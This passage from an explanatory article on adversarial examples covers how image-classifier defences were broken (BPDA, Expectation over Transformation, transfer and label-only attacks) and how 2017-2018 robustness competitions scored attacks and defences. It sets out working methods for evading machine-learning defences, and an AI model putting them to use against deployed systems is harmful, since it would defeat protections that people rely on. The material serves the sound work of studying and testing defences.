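The statistical detectors failed for more specific reasons. One relied on adversarial digits using the last principal components more than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this finding and traced it to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black in natural digits but which the attacks had slightly brightened. An attacker could leave the border unchanged, and the difference did not exist on CIFAR-10. Another detector flagged images whose inner-layer outputs differed from those of the training data, but on CIFAR-10, adversarial images looked more typical than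 their originals 80% of the time.

Five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness against a fully informed attacker, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images. On MNIST, the detector based on inner-layer outputs raised the average distance between original and altered images from 2.05 to 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes.

The detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its answers varied. Their first attack, built with the combined function, failed on 60% of images. The detector computed the variation from probabilities, so the loss changed by orders of magnitude during the search, and no single value of c worked. They identified the problem and evaded the detector with a different loss. A defender who had made the same first attempt in good faith could have published the 60%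 failure rate as evidence of robustness against an adaptive attack.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, was the largest of the three studies. It appeared in February 2018, before that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had met. It examined nine papers accepted by the conference, all of which claimed some resistance to white-box attacks. It excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

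Distilled networks had learned to hide their gradients as a side effect of training. In seven of the nine papers, Athalye and colleagues found that the design of the defence itself made gradients unusable, and they called this form of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients". They described three ways in which it arises:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is unstable.
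- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, often a defence that runs a network repeatedly and feeds each result into the next run. The gradient through the whole chain shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a later textbook treatment, keeps the same classification.

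Most defenders had not set out to hide anything, so Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. An unlimited attacker can replace a bird with a picture of a bicycle, so success should reach 100%.
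- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 tries inside the permitted region, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes does not raise the attack's success rate.

Some of these signs were already visible in the defenders' own results. One paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack, but only 67% against images transferred from another model. In another paper, an attack allowed unlimited changes failed at least 70% of the time, even on the paper's weakest model. These checks can reveal a faulty attack, but passing them proves little, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

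### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Many of the defences put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the system's gradient is the gradient of f at g(x) multiplied by the derivative of g. If g rounds pixel values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the system's gradient is too.

A useful preprocessor must leave the picture recognisable, however, so g(x) is close to x. The derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. Athalye and colleagues therefore replaced the derivative of g with 1:

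∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

They called the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A neural network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass. The attacker uses the real g in the forward pass, so the answer matches the deployed system's, and replaces g with the approximation only in the backward pass.

The two-pixel model from earlier shows the effect. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, and it labels an image "bird" when s is positive. Suppose a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the model computes the score. The image (0.52, 0.38) becomes (0.5, 0.4), which scores 0.2. Raising or lowering either original pixel by 0.001 doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the image, and a tester would record it as robust.

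With BPDA, the attacker uses the gradient of s at the rounded point, which is (2, −1). To lower the score, the attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Steps of 0.02, within a limit of 0.1 per pixel, give this path:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0.38) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 | bird |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 | bird |
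| 2 | (0.48, 0.42) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 | bird |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.44) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 | bird |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.46) | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.1 | bicycle |

The first three steps appear to have no effect, but the substitute gradient keeps moving both pixels in the right direction until they cross a rounding boundary. In a real network, the substitute gradient is only roughly right at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

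The method also works when g(x) does not resemble x, because the attacker can use the derivative of any smooth function that approximates g. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass. When they used the ramp on the forward pass as well, the attack became many times weaker, because it was then searching for errors in the smoothed model instead of the deployed one.

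### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence picks a transformation t, such as a random crop or resize, each time it receives an image x, and computes f(t(x)), where f is the model. The attacker knows how the defender chooses t but cannot predict the next choice, so an image that fools the model under one choice may fail under the next.

The attacker should therefore look for an image that fools the model on average over all the choices. The average is a weighted sum in which the weights do not depend on the image, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. It follows that

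∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ],

where E is the average over t. The attacker draws k transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages them. This technique, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), comes from earlier work by Athalye and others.

An invented example shows why one draw is not enough. The gradient for a pixel is +5 under half of the transformations and −3 under the other half, so its average is +1 and the attacker should brighten the pixel. A single draw has the right sign only half the time. The average of ten draws does about 83% of the time, and the average of a hundred does more than 99% of the time.

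One of the ICLR defences resized each image at random and then padded it with zeros at a random position, with 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations and called a stronger attack over many more of them "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples new combinations at every step, so it doesn't have to try them all. It cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

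The original test of a defence that switched off neurons at random was even weaker, because the attacker took only one step, using one random draw. A stronger attack that averaged ten draws at each step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### Which ICLR defences fell

Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the nine defences and partly broke a seventh, under each paper's own threat model.

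| Defence | Images | Defenders' own result | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | no success for an attack aimed at the detector | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% accuracy for the best versions | 0% |
| Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | one-step attack only | 0% |
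| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | attack success under 5% for the strongest version | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | claim upheld | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder. The limit on pixel changes for cascade adversarial training was also about half the limit for the other CIFAR-10 defences.

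PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both used a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to replace a suspicious input with a similar, natural-looking one. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the complete system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems by computing gradients as if the replacement step returned its input unchanged.

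For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first tried reparameterisation, searching only among images that the generator could produce, which a perfect clean-up would leave unchanged. They found adversarial examples for every digit they tried, but the real clean-up was imperfect and altered these images just enough to spoil the attack. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's partial resistance therefore depended on an error in its own clean-up, and there was no reason to expect that error to withstand further attacks.

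Two groups of defenders qualified their claims in correspondence with Athalye and colleagues. Guo and colleagues, who had proposed input transformations as a defence, said that one of them, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean pictures, might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the process worked. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than white-box robustness. Ma and colleagues said that they had never intended local intrinsic dimensionality as a defence, but their paper had argued that it detected adversarial images reliably and reported their own failed attack as evidence. Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without targeting it, by making images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

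Four of the nine teams had published complete source code by the time Athalye and colleagues did their study. Athalye's group re-implemented all the defences and released that code with the attacks, so others could check the breaks. Researchers later broke competition-winning defences too, and a 2020 study of adaptive attacks found the same weakness in newer defences.

### Why adversarial training held

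Both surviving defences trained the network on adversarial examples. At each training step, the version by Mądry and colleagues uses PGD to approximate the most harmful permitted change to each image, then adjusts the network to label the altered image correctly.

This method tries to remove the errors themselves, without adding rounding, randomness or extra computation for an attacker to work around. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that gradient attacks on the resulting network still worked on some images but could not push accuracy below the level its developers had reported. The developers had run every test on the list of warning signs and claimed only partial robustness, so some successful attacks were expected. On CIFAR-10, the network still failed on more than half of the images under attack, even though no pixel value changed by more than 8 steps out of 256.

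Adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used during training. The thermometer encoding team reported 80% accuracy when they combined their method with adversarial training, but they had trained against a weaker attack designed for encoded images. BPDA cut accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training without the encoding. Cascade adversarial training relied partly on one-step attacks, which need less computation, and reached about 16% accuracy, while the Mądry method kept more than 70% with the same limit on pixel changes. The two methods differ in other ways, so the training attack may not explain the whole gap.

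Athalye and colleagues also noted that adversarial training had proved difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training a network only against ℓ∞ changes gave it little protection against changes measured in other ways. Attackers in the unrestricted 2018 challenge would not have to keep their changes within a limit on any of these measures.

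## The 2017 and 2018 competitions and how they awarded points

Three researchers carried out the study of the ICLR defences, choosing their targets and reading each design before attacking it. The 2017 and 2018 contests involved many more people, but most of the attackers had never seen the defences they faced. The organisers also had to combine many test results into one ranking, and the formula they chose affected which defences won and which attacks were worth building.

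### The rules of the 2017 contest

Google Brain announced its contest in May 2017 and accepted final entries until 1 October. The contest had three tracks, for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. In the targeted track, each image came with a target label. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on 100 cloud machines. Attackers could not read the defences or send them test queries, so they had to develop attacks on other networks and rely on those attacks transferring to the defences.

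The organisers released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. They collected new pictures to make sure that no team had trained on them, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This procedure favours pictures that standard networks classify correctly. InceptionV3, a widely used network, mislabels 22% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, found that it mislabelled only 3.1% of the contest's development images. The contest's scores are therefore not comparable with accuracies on ImageNet.

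For each batch of 100 images, the organisers randomly set the most an attack could change any pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps out of 255. They told the attacking program the limit, then projected its output back into the permitted ℓ∞ ball. This removed any excess change without disqualifying the attack, so nobody had to rule on whether an image was valid. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. The winning non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds, so the time limit restricted what attackers could try.

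An attack earned nothing for an image it failed to produce in time, and a defence earned nothing for an image it failed to label. The organisers also used a defence to score attackers only if it had processed every image, so that nobody gained or lost by making a defence crash. They applied the same condition to attacks when scoring defenders, so an attack that was highly effective on 49 batches but timed out on the fiftieth would not affect the defenders' scores.

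Kurakin and colleagues gave one point for each success and divided by the number of attempts. With yₖ as the true label of image xₖ, and the square bracket again worth 1 if true and 0 if false,

score of attack a = average over defences d and images k of [d(a(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ],

score of defence d = average over attacks a and images k of [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ].

For a targeted attack, the first bracket instead requires the defence to output the target label. The defenders' average included both kinds of attack. Dividing the published point totals by the scores shows that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences met the condition on crashes.

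### The winners

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, came first in all three tracks. Its attack changed the way an iterative gradient attack chooses its direction. Such attacks tend to fit the networks they are run on too closely, and the resulting images then fail on other networks. TSAIL therefore kept a running total g of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), clipped to valid pixel values.

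Here J is the loss, α is the step size, and the division gives every gradient the same total size. With μ = 1, as in the non-targeted entry, directions that recur from step to step accumulate, while those that keep reversing cancel out. The team ran ten steps against the combined logits of eight known networks. According to Sharma and colleagues, the team chose these networks mainly for how likely defenders were to use them.

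This attack fooled defences on 78.2% of attempts, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' one-step baseline. Targeted attacks were much weaker. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted tests, so it attacked several popular networks directly, expecting that defenders had built on them. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives the weights for each network in that entry, which won with 40.2%. The figure partly reflects how many defenders had reused the same public networks.

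The winning defence tried to clean each image before classifying it. Cleaning always leaves small errors, and these can grow as they pass through a classifier's layers. TSAIL therefore trained its cleaning network to minimise

L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁,

where x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned version of its altered copy, and fₗ is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The cleaned image had to look right to the classifier, even if some pixels were still wrong. For training, the team applied one-step and iterative attacks to 20,000 ImageNet pictures.

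The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image, ran 30 of these random versions through a public adversarially trained network, and averaged the predictions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, reported that the same network without the randomisation scored 77.3% and came 56th.

### A first place with 11.8% in the worst case

After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that lowered it most, but they did not use this figure in the ranking.

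| Rank | Defence | Average over attacks | Against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (cleaning network) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim (random resizing and padding) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko (median filter) | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline (adversarially trained network) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

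The winning entry mislabelled more than 88% of the images under at least one attack, and the entry with the best worst-case score finished 24th.

Such a failure barely lowers the average, because each attack has a weight of only 1/145. If TSAIL had labelled every image correctly under its worst attack, its score would have risen by only 0.6 points, while its lead over second place was 3 points. At most 12 of the 145 attacks can have pushed TSAIL below 50%, since more would have brought its average below 95.3%. That average is a strong result against an attacker picked at random from the entrants, but a real attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works.

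A defence's average score also depends on which attacks are entered. Fifty more copies of the one-step baseline attack would have raised the average scores of most defences without making any of them more robust. Adding weak attacks does not change a defence's worst-case score.

Averaging had two advantages, though neither makes 95.3% a measure of robustness. Teams could enter both attacks and defences, so under a worst-case ranking, a team that guessed a rival's design could have ruined the rival's ranking with one specialised attack. Under the average, the same attack would have lowered the rival's score by less than a point. A worst-case ranking would also have made each defence's score depend on a single attack program.

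The worst-case score does not show that the 24th entry was robust either. It is still an upper bound on robustness, taken over attacks that nobody had designed for this defence. The entry also had the best worst-case score of 107, so luck may have helped. Perhaps few attackers had expected its components. The attacks were uneven too. Each succeeded on at most 34.1% of images against the defence that resisted it best, and TSAIL's succeeded on only 13.6%.

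### Counting an image as safe only if every attack fails

Both scores miss an attacker who picks a different method for each image. A stricter score counts an image only if the defence labels it correctly under every attack:

worst-attack score = minimum over attacks a of the average over images k of [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ],

per-image score = average over images k of the minimum over attacks a of [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ].

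The two formulas differ only in whether the minimum or the average is taken first. An image that the model classifies correctly under every attack is also classified correctly under the worst one, so the per-image score cannot exceed the worst-attack score, which cannot exceed the average across attacks. Of the three, the per-image score is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends it for tests that use several attacks.

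An invented contest with ten images, two defences and three attacks shows how much the choice matters. Attacks 1 and 2 never fool defence P, but attack 3 fools it on nine images. Each attack fools defence Q on four images.

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst attack | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% to 60% |

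P has the higher average accuracy, but Q has the higher accuracy against its worst attack. Q's per-image score depends on which images each attack succeeds on. If all three attacks succeed on the same four images, Q still classifies the other six correctly and scores 60%. If attack 1 succeeds on images 1 to 4, attack 2 on images 5 to 8, and attack 3 on images 9, 10, 1 and 2, then Q classifies no image correctly under all three attacks and scores zero, below P. The accuracies in the first three columns are the same in both cases, so calculating the per-image score requires the results for each image.

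With as many attacks as the 2017 contest had, a defence's average and worst-attack scores can be far higher than its per-image score. Suppose each of 145 attacks fools a defence on only 35 of the 5,000 images, but together they fool it on every image. The average and worst-attack scores are then both 99.3%, and the per-image score is zero.

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) kept the 2017 format but adopted the per-image rule, counting an image as correct only if the defence withstood every attacker on it. The winning defence, described in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), scored 50.6% against 48 attackers, about 10 points ahead of the runner-up. This score is only loosely comparable with 95.3%, because the 2018 rules allowed changes of 32 brightness steps, twice the 2017 maximum. The team also applied the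 per-image rule to the 2017 winner, using only the five best attacks from 2017, and it classified 0.04% of the images correctly.

The CAAD winner was trained on adversarial examples and had extra layers to smooth the network's internal outputs. In its developers' own white-box test, which used 2,000 steps of PGD and changed each pixel value by up to 16 levels, it labelled 42.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The test was fairly easy on the defence because the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Most 2017 entrants lacked the computing power for such training. The developers used 128 graphics processors, and training the larger of their two baseline networks took about 52 hours.

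### White-box attacks on the 2017 winners

The 2017 rules kept the defences hidden during the contest, but entrants later published their code. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the released code and trained model to attack the cleaning network. Every part of the system had usable gradients, so they did not need a technique for recovering them. Ordinary PGD, run through the cleaner and the classifier together, reduced accuracy to 0% with a limit of 4 brightness steps, the smallest of the contest's four limits. It also produced any chosen wrong label 100% of the time.

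The designers' paper had reported white-box tests in which the attacker knew the classifier but was unaware of the cleaner. The designers acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner called such an attacker "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini replied that this category existed only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker, and that a serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be in place.

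The second-placed method was the random resizing and padding that fell to 0% accuracy in the study of the ICLR defences. That study put the randomisation in front of an ordinary InceptionV3, but the contest entry used an adversarially trained network, so the 0% does not measure the entry itself. It does show that the randomisation, which had lifted that network from 56th place to second, adds little against an attacker who knows about it. A similar but milder caution applies to the winner, because its entry combined four classifiers, each with its own cleaner, and Athalye and Carlini attacked the released implementation.

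Neither result contradicts the contest's scores, since the contest tested only attackers without access. But even in the black-box setting, the scores depended on the attacks available in 2017. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks of CAAD 2018, tested two attacks on the top two 2017 defences at the new limit of 32 steps. TSAIL's momentum attack, cut to seven iterations to meet a tighter time limit, fooled the cleaning network on 69.9% of the development images and the randomised defence on 71.5%. Sharma and colleagues' own attack fooled them on 100% and 99.9%, respectively.

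That attack was a network trained in advance to turn any picture into an adversarial one, an idea from the team that had come fourth in the 2017 non-targeted track. Because the slow part, the training, happened before the contest, the time limit no longer restricted it. The team had a network trained for changes of up to 16 steps and doubled the changes it produced. Both 2017 defences relied partly on public networks that had been used to train the attack, so its training included some information about its targets. Because the limit had doubled, the result also does not break the defences under the 2017 rules.

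### One defence and a public list of attacks

Mądry's group at MIT ran a different kind of contest in 2017, in which everybody attacked a single defence. The group published the training code and architecture of an adversarially trained digit classifier but kept its weights secret (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *mnist challenge*). An entrant altered all 10,000 MNIST test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and emailed the result. The organisers checked that the changes were within the limit, ran the secret network on the images and added the attack to a public leaderboard if it beat the existing ones. They also published a hash of the model file at the start, so that anyone could later confirm they had not swapped in a stronger network.

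A second challenge applied the same rules to CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness steps. After each challenge's black-box phase, the group released the weights and opened a leaderboard that ranked white-box attacks by how much they reduced the model's accuracy.

| Challenge | Best black-box attack | Organisers' first white-box PGD result | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.76% | 89.62% | 88.00% (August 2021) |
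| CIFAR-10 | 63.39% | 47.04% | 44.71% (by August 2018) |

Both challenges tested the same network under black-box and white-box attacks, which the 2017 Google contest could not do. On CIFAR-10, the black-box phase overstated robust accuracy by at least 18 points. No outsider's entry in that phase beat the organisers' own attack, according to *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). On MNIST, outsiders' black-box attacks lowered accuracy from 96.08% to 92.76% in about three months, but the organisers' standard PGD attack lowered it further as soon as it could use the network's weights.

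The white-box MNIST list is also some of the best evidence that a robustness claim from this period was close to right. For almost four years, researchers submitted new attacks on a network whose parameters were all public, and they lowered its accuracy by 1.62 points. The first entries on the list also show the effect of per-image scoring. PGD from one starting point left accuracy at 92.52%, while PGD with 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%, because the attacker could keep whichever run succeeded on each image.

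This format suits testing a claim about one defence, because every attacker works on the same target and each improvement builds on a known record. It does not rank defences, and the defence's owner must be willing to publish everything. The small decline holds only for the stated limit on pixel changes.

### Perturbation size as the score

The NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge let attackers query each defence with up to 1,000 images of their own design per picture, and gave them only the predicted label in return. The organisers, mainly from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain and EPFL in Lausanne, considered it much easier to withstand general-purpose transferred images than attacks made for one model (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). The pictures were 64 by 64 pixels and belonged to 200 categories.

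There was no fixed limit on the size of the change. For each picture, the organisers measured the ℓ2 distance between the original and the altered copy:

defence score = median over images of the smallest distance that any of the top five attacks needed,

attack score = median over images and the top five defences of the distance the attack needed.

Defenders wanted a high score and attackers a low one. Even a slight improvement to an attack earned credit, whereas under a fixed limit of 16 steps, an attack that needs 17 earns nothing. Like the per-image score, the defence score uses the best attack on each image separately.

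The organisers chose the median so that outliers would not distort the result, but a defence can be almost worthless on just under half of all images without any effect on its median. Suppose that attackers must alter five images by distances of 0.1, 0.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 to fool one defence, and by 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 to fool another. The first would win because its median is higher, 2.0 against 1.7. Yet an attacker limited to a distance of 1 could fool the first defence on two of the five images and the second on none. The mean would put the second defence ahead, 1.7 against 1.3.

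Two rules barred strategies that relied on hiding information from the attacker. Every defence had to return the same output each time it was given the same image, which would have excluded the random resizing that came second in 2017. It also had to process images one at a time with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not detect an attack from the sequence of queries. The organisers penalised crashes more harshly than in 2017. If a defence returned an error on a legitimate image, they counted that image as adversarial, and if an attack failed, they recorded a plain grey image in place of its output.

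Attackers saw only the labels a defence returned, so they could not compute its gradients. One existing method starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. This takes many queries. The winning non-targeted attack avoided most of them by computing promising directions on 11 networks of its own. It then queried the defence to find how far along each direction the label changed, and used the remaining queries to refine the best result.

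The runners-up in the targeted track, who describe their method in *Guessing Smart* (2018), had studied the previous year's winners. Cleaning networks and random resizing both tend to remove fine-grained noise, so the team concentrated its guesses on smooth, coarse patterns. *Guessing Smart* also treats the five best defences as a fair picture of the state of the art because more than 60 teams had competed, although the team had not yet seen how most of them worked.

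The three best defences all used adversarial training. The first-placed team trained its networks to label ordinary images correctly and to keep their outputs nearly the same even on the nearby image that changed them most. The team's paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), reported a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up in mean distance, though the official score was the median. The switch from cleaning and randomisation in 2017 to adversarial training in 2018 fits the idea that allowing queries and banning randomness rewarded sturdier defences. But the rules can't fully explain the switch, because smaller images also made adversarial training require far less computation, and another year of research had passed.

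Brendel and colleagues then attacked the three best defences with full access, as other researchers had done with the 2017 winners. The improvement over the baseline defences carried over to this setting only "to a small extent". With 1,000 queries per image, the winning black-box attacks came much closer to the white-box results than the organisers' baseline attacks had.

The organisers calculated that testing every attack against every defence could take up to 925 days on one graphics processor, assuming 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image at 40 milliseconds each. During the contest they therefore tested each new entry only against the current top five on the other side. To choose the top five, they ran all pairs on ten images, dropped the worse half, doubled the number of images and repeated until ten attacks and ten defences remained. This cut the maximum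 time to 82 days.

The saving made it harder to learn whether a particular defence could be broken. An attack that always beat one of the top five defences and never beat the other four would succeed on a fifth of the pairs that made up its score, too few to change the median. The elimination rounds would discard it, so it would never count against the defence it had broken. In the 2017 contest, the same attack would have earned less than 1% of the possible points. Both contests rewarded attacks that worked against many defences, so a team had little reason to spend months studying one.

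## The rules of the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, 2018

Brown and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge in September 2018 as a contest with no closing date. Attackers would be allowed to see the code and parameters of every defence and to submit any picture, though attackers in 2017 were allowed neither. A single image could break a defence and earn a prize, so teams would have had a reason to study one defence closely.

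The challenge was planned in two phases, a warm-up with three fixed attacks and then a prize contest. The contest was to open once defenders had conclusively beaten the warm-up attacks. Brown and colleagues published draft rules for the contest and asked for comments, especially about loopholes that would let someone win without meeting the contest's aim.

### The bird-or-bicycle task

A defence takes an image and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The organisers wanted a task that people can do reliably on any picture, and that existing classifiers could already do perfectly on ordinary test photographs. They also avoided tasks that a hand-written program could solve, such as reversing a string of text. Requiring entries to use machine learning would not have helped, because the organisers expected the best entries to be borderline cases under whatever definition they chose.

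The organisers took their images from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs, and kept only those that every human labeller called obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. They therefore discarded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and pictures without an obvious answer, such as an aerial view of a park.

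A defence loses if it makes one confident mistake. Let B be the set of images that all human judges call a bird, and C the set that they all call a bicycle. A defence f meets the contest's goal if

f(x) ≠ "bicycle" for every x in B, and f(x) ≠ "bird" for every x in C.

Images outside both sets do not count, whatever label the defence gives them. Any answer other than "abstain" qualifies as "confident", regardless of its probability. Defenders may use any method to decide when to abstain.

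Unlike robust accuracy, this standard involves no average over test images. Goodfellow, one of the proposal's six authors, later explained why an average can mislead. In the usual test, as Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, described it, the starting images are a random sample and the attacker chooses only how to change them. A real attacker can often choose the starting image too. Such an attacker can try ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, then submit that picture again and again. If the classifier errs on a share r of pictures, the search takes 1/r attempts on average, and the error rate over m submissions is about

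(m − 1/r) / m.

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker needs about 50 attempts and then causes an error every time, for a total error rate of 99.5%. To keep the total error rate to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. Abstaining on doubtful pictures lowers r, but Goodfellow noted that the attack still works unless r reaches zero.

Goodfellow suggested a model that keeps changing after it is deployed. In the simplest version, the model remembers every image it has received and abstains on repeats. He thought the contest's winner would probably need some defence against repeated mistakes. But memory alone would not be enough under the draft rules, because a single mistake breaks the defence, and attackers can search for one on their own copy of the model.

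### Why the organisers dropped the norm ball

A norm ball limits how much an attacker can change an image, so testers don't have to label it again. If no pixel changes by more than a few brightness steps, a picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird. Without the limit, people have to judge every image. Brown and colleagues accepted this extra work because a model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly. An attacker can also try many unaltered photographs until the model misclassifies one.

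Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) had made a fuller case two months earlier in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They classified attackers by what an attacker is free to submit, and looked for real situations that matched each description.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
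| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

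Norm-ball research comes closest to the first row, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service where an attacker would need to make this kind of undetectable change. Papers often imagined someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but that person could more easily knock the sign over. Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

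The bird-or-bicycle contest belongs in the fourth row because the attacker may submit any image that is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. Carlini helped design the contest and still defended the use of norm balls the following year. These positions are compatible, because a model that withstands attacks inside the ball may still fail outside it.

Brown and colleagues also estimated what share of all possible images norm-ball attacks can reach. They considered pictures of 229 by 229 pixels, or 52,441 pixels in all, each with 256 possible values. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 16 steps, they allowed at most 32 values per pixel. For the 40,152 test images of the 2014 ImageNet contest, the share is at most

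40,152 × 32^52,441 / 256^52,441 = 40,152 / 8^52,441.

The share is about 10^−47,354, since the base-10 logarithm of 8^52,441 is about 47,358.9 and that of 40,152 is about 4.6. Brown and colleagues give 10^−4,494, which does not follow from their formula. The formula also omits the option of leaving a pixel unchanged, which would bring the number of possible values to 33, and treats each pixel as a single number, although colour images have three per pixel. With both corrections, the share is about 10^−139,970.

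Their conclusion that the share is vanishingly small holds despite these errors, but it is weak evidence about norm balls in particular. If the attacker could change each pixel by 120 steps, enough to fade any picture to an almost uniform grey, the original method would still give a share of about 10^−1,465. Nearly all possible images are noise, which the contest would reject anyway. Comparing the norm ball with all recognisable pictures of birds and bicycles would be more useful, but nobody knows how to count those. Slight rotations and unaltered photographs that fool a classifier are better evidence that the norm ball leaves out attacks that matter.

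### From an uploaded image to a prize

Suppose a team runs a defence on its own computers and finds that the defence labels a photograph of a flamingo "bicycle". The defence is staked, meaning that whoever breaks it wins a small prize. The team uploads the photograph to a service run by the organisers.

A team can submit up to ten images a day if its email address is linked to a paper on the preprint server arXiv. Other researchers have to email the review board first. The organisers limit submissions because people have to examine each image.

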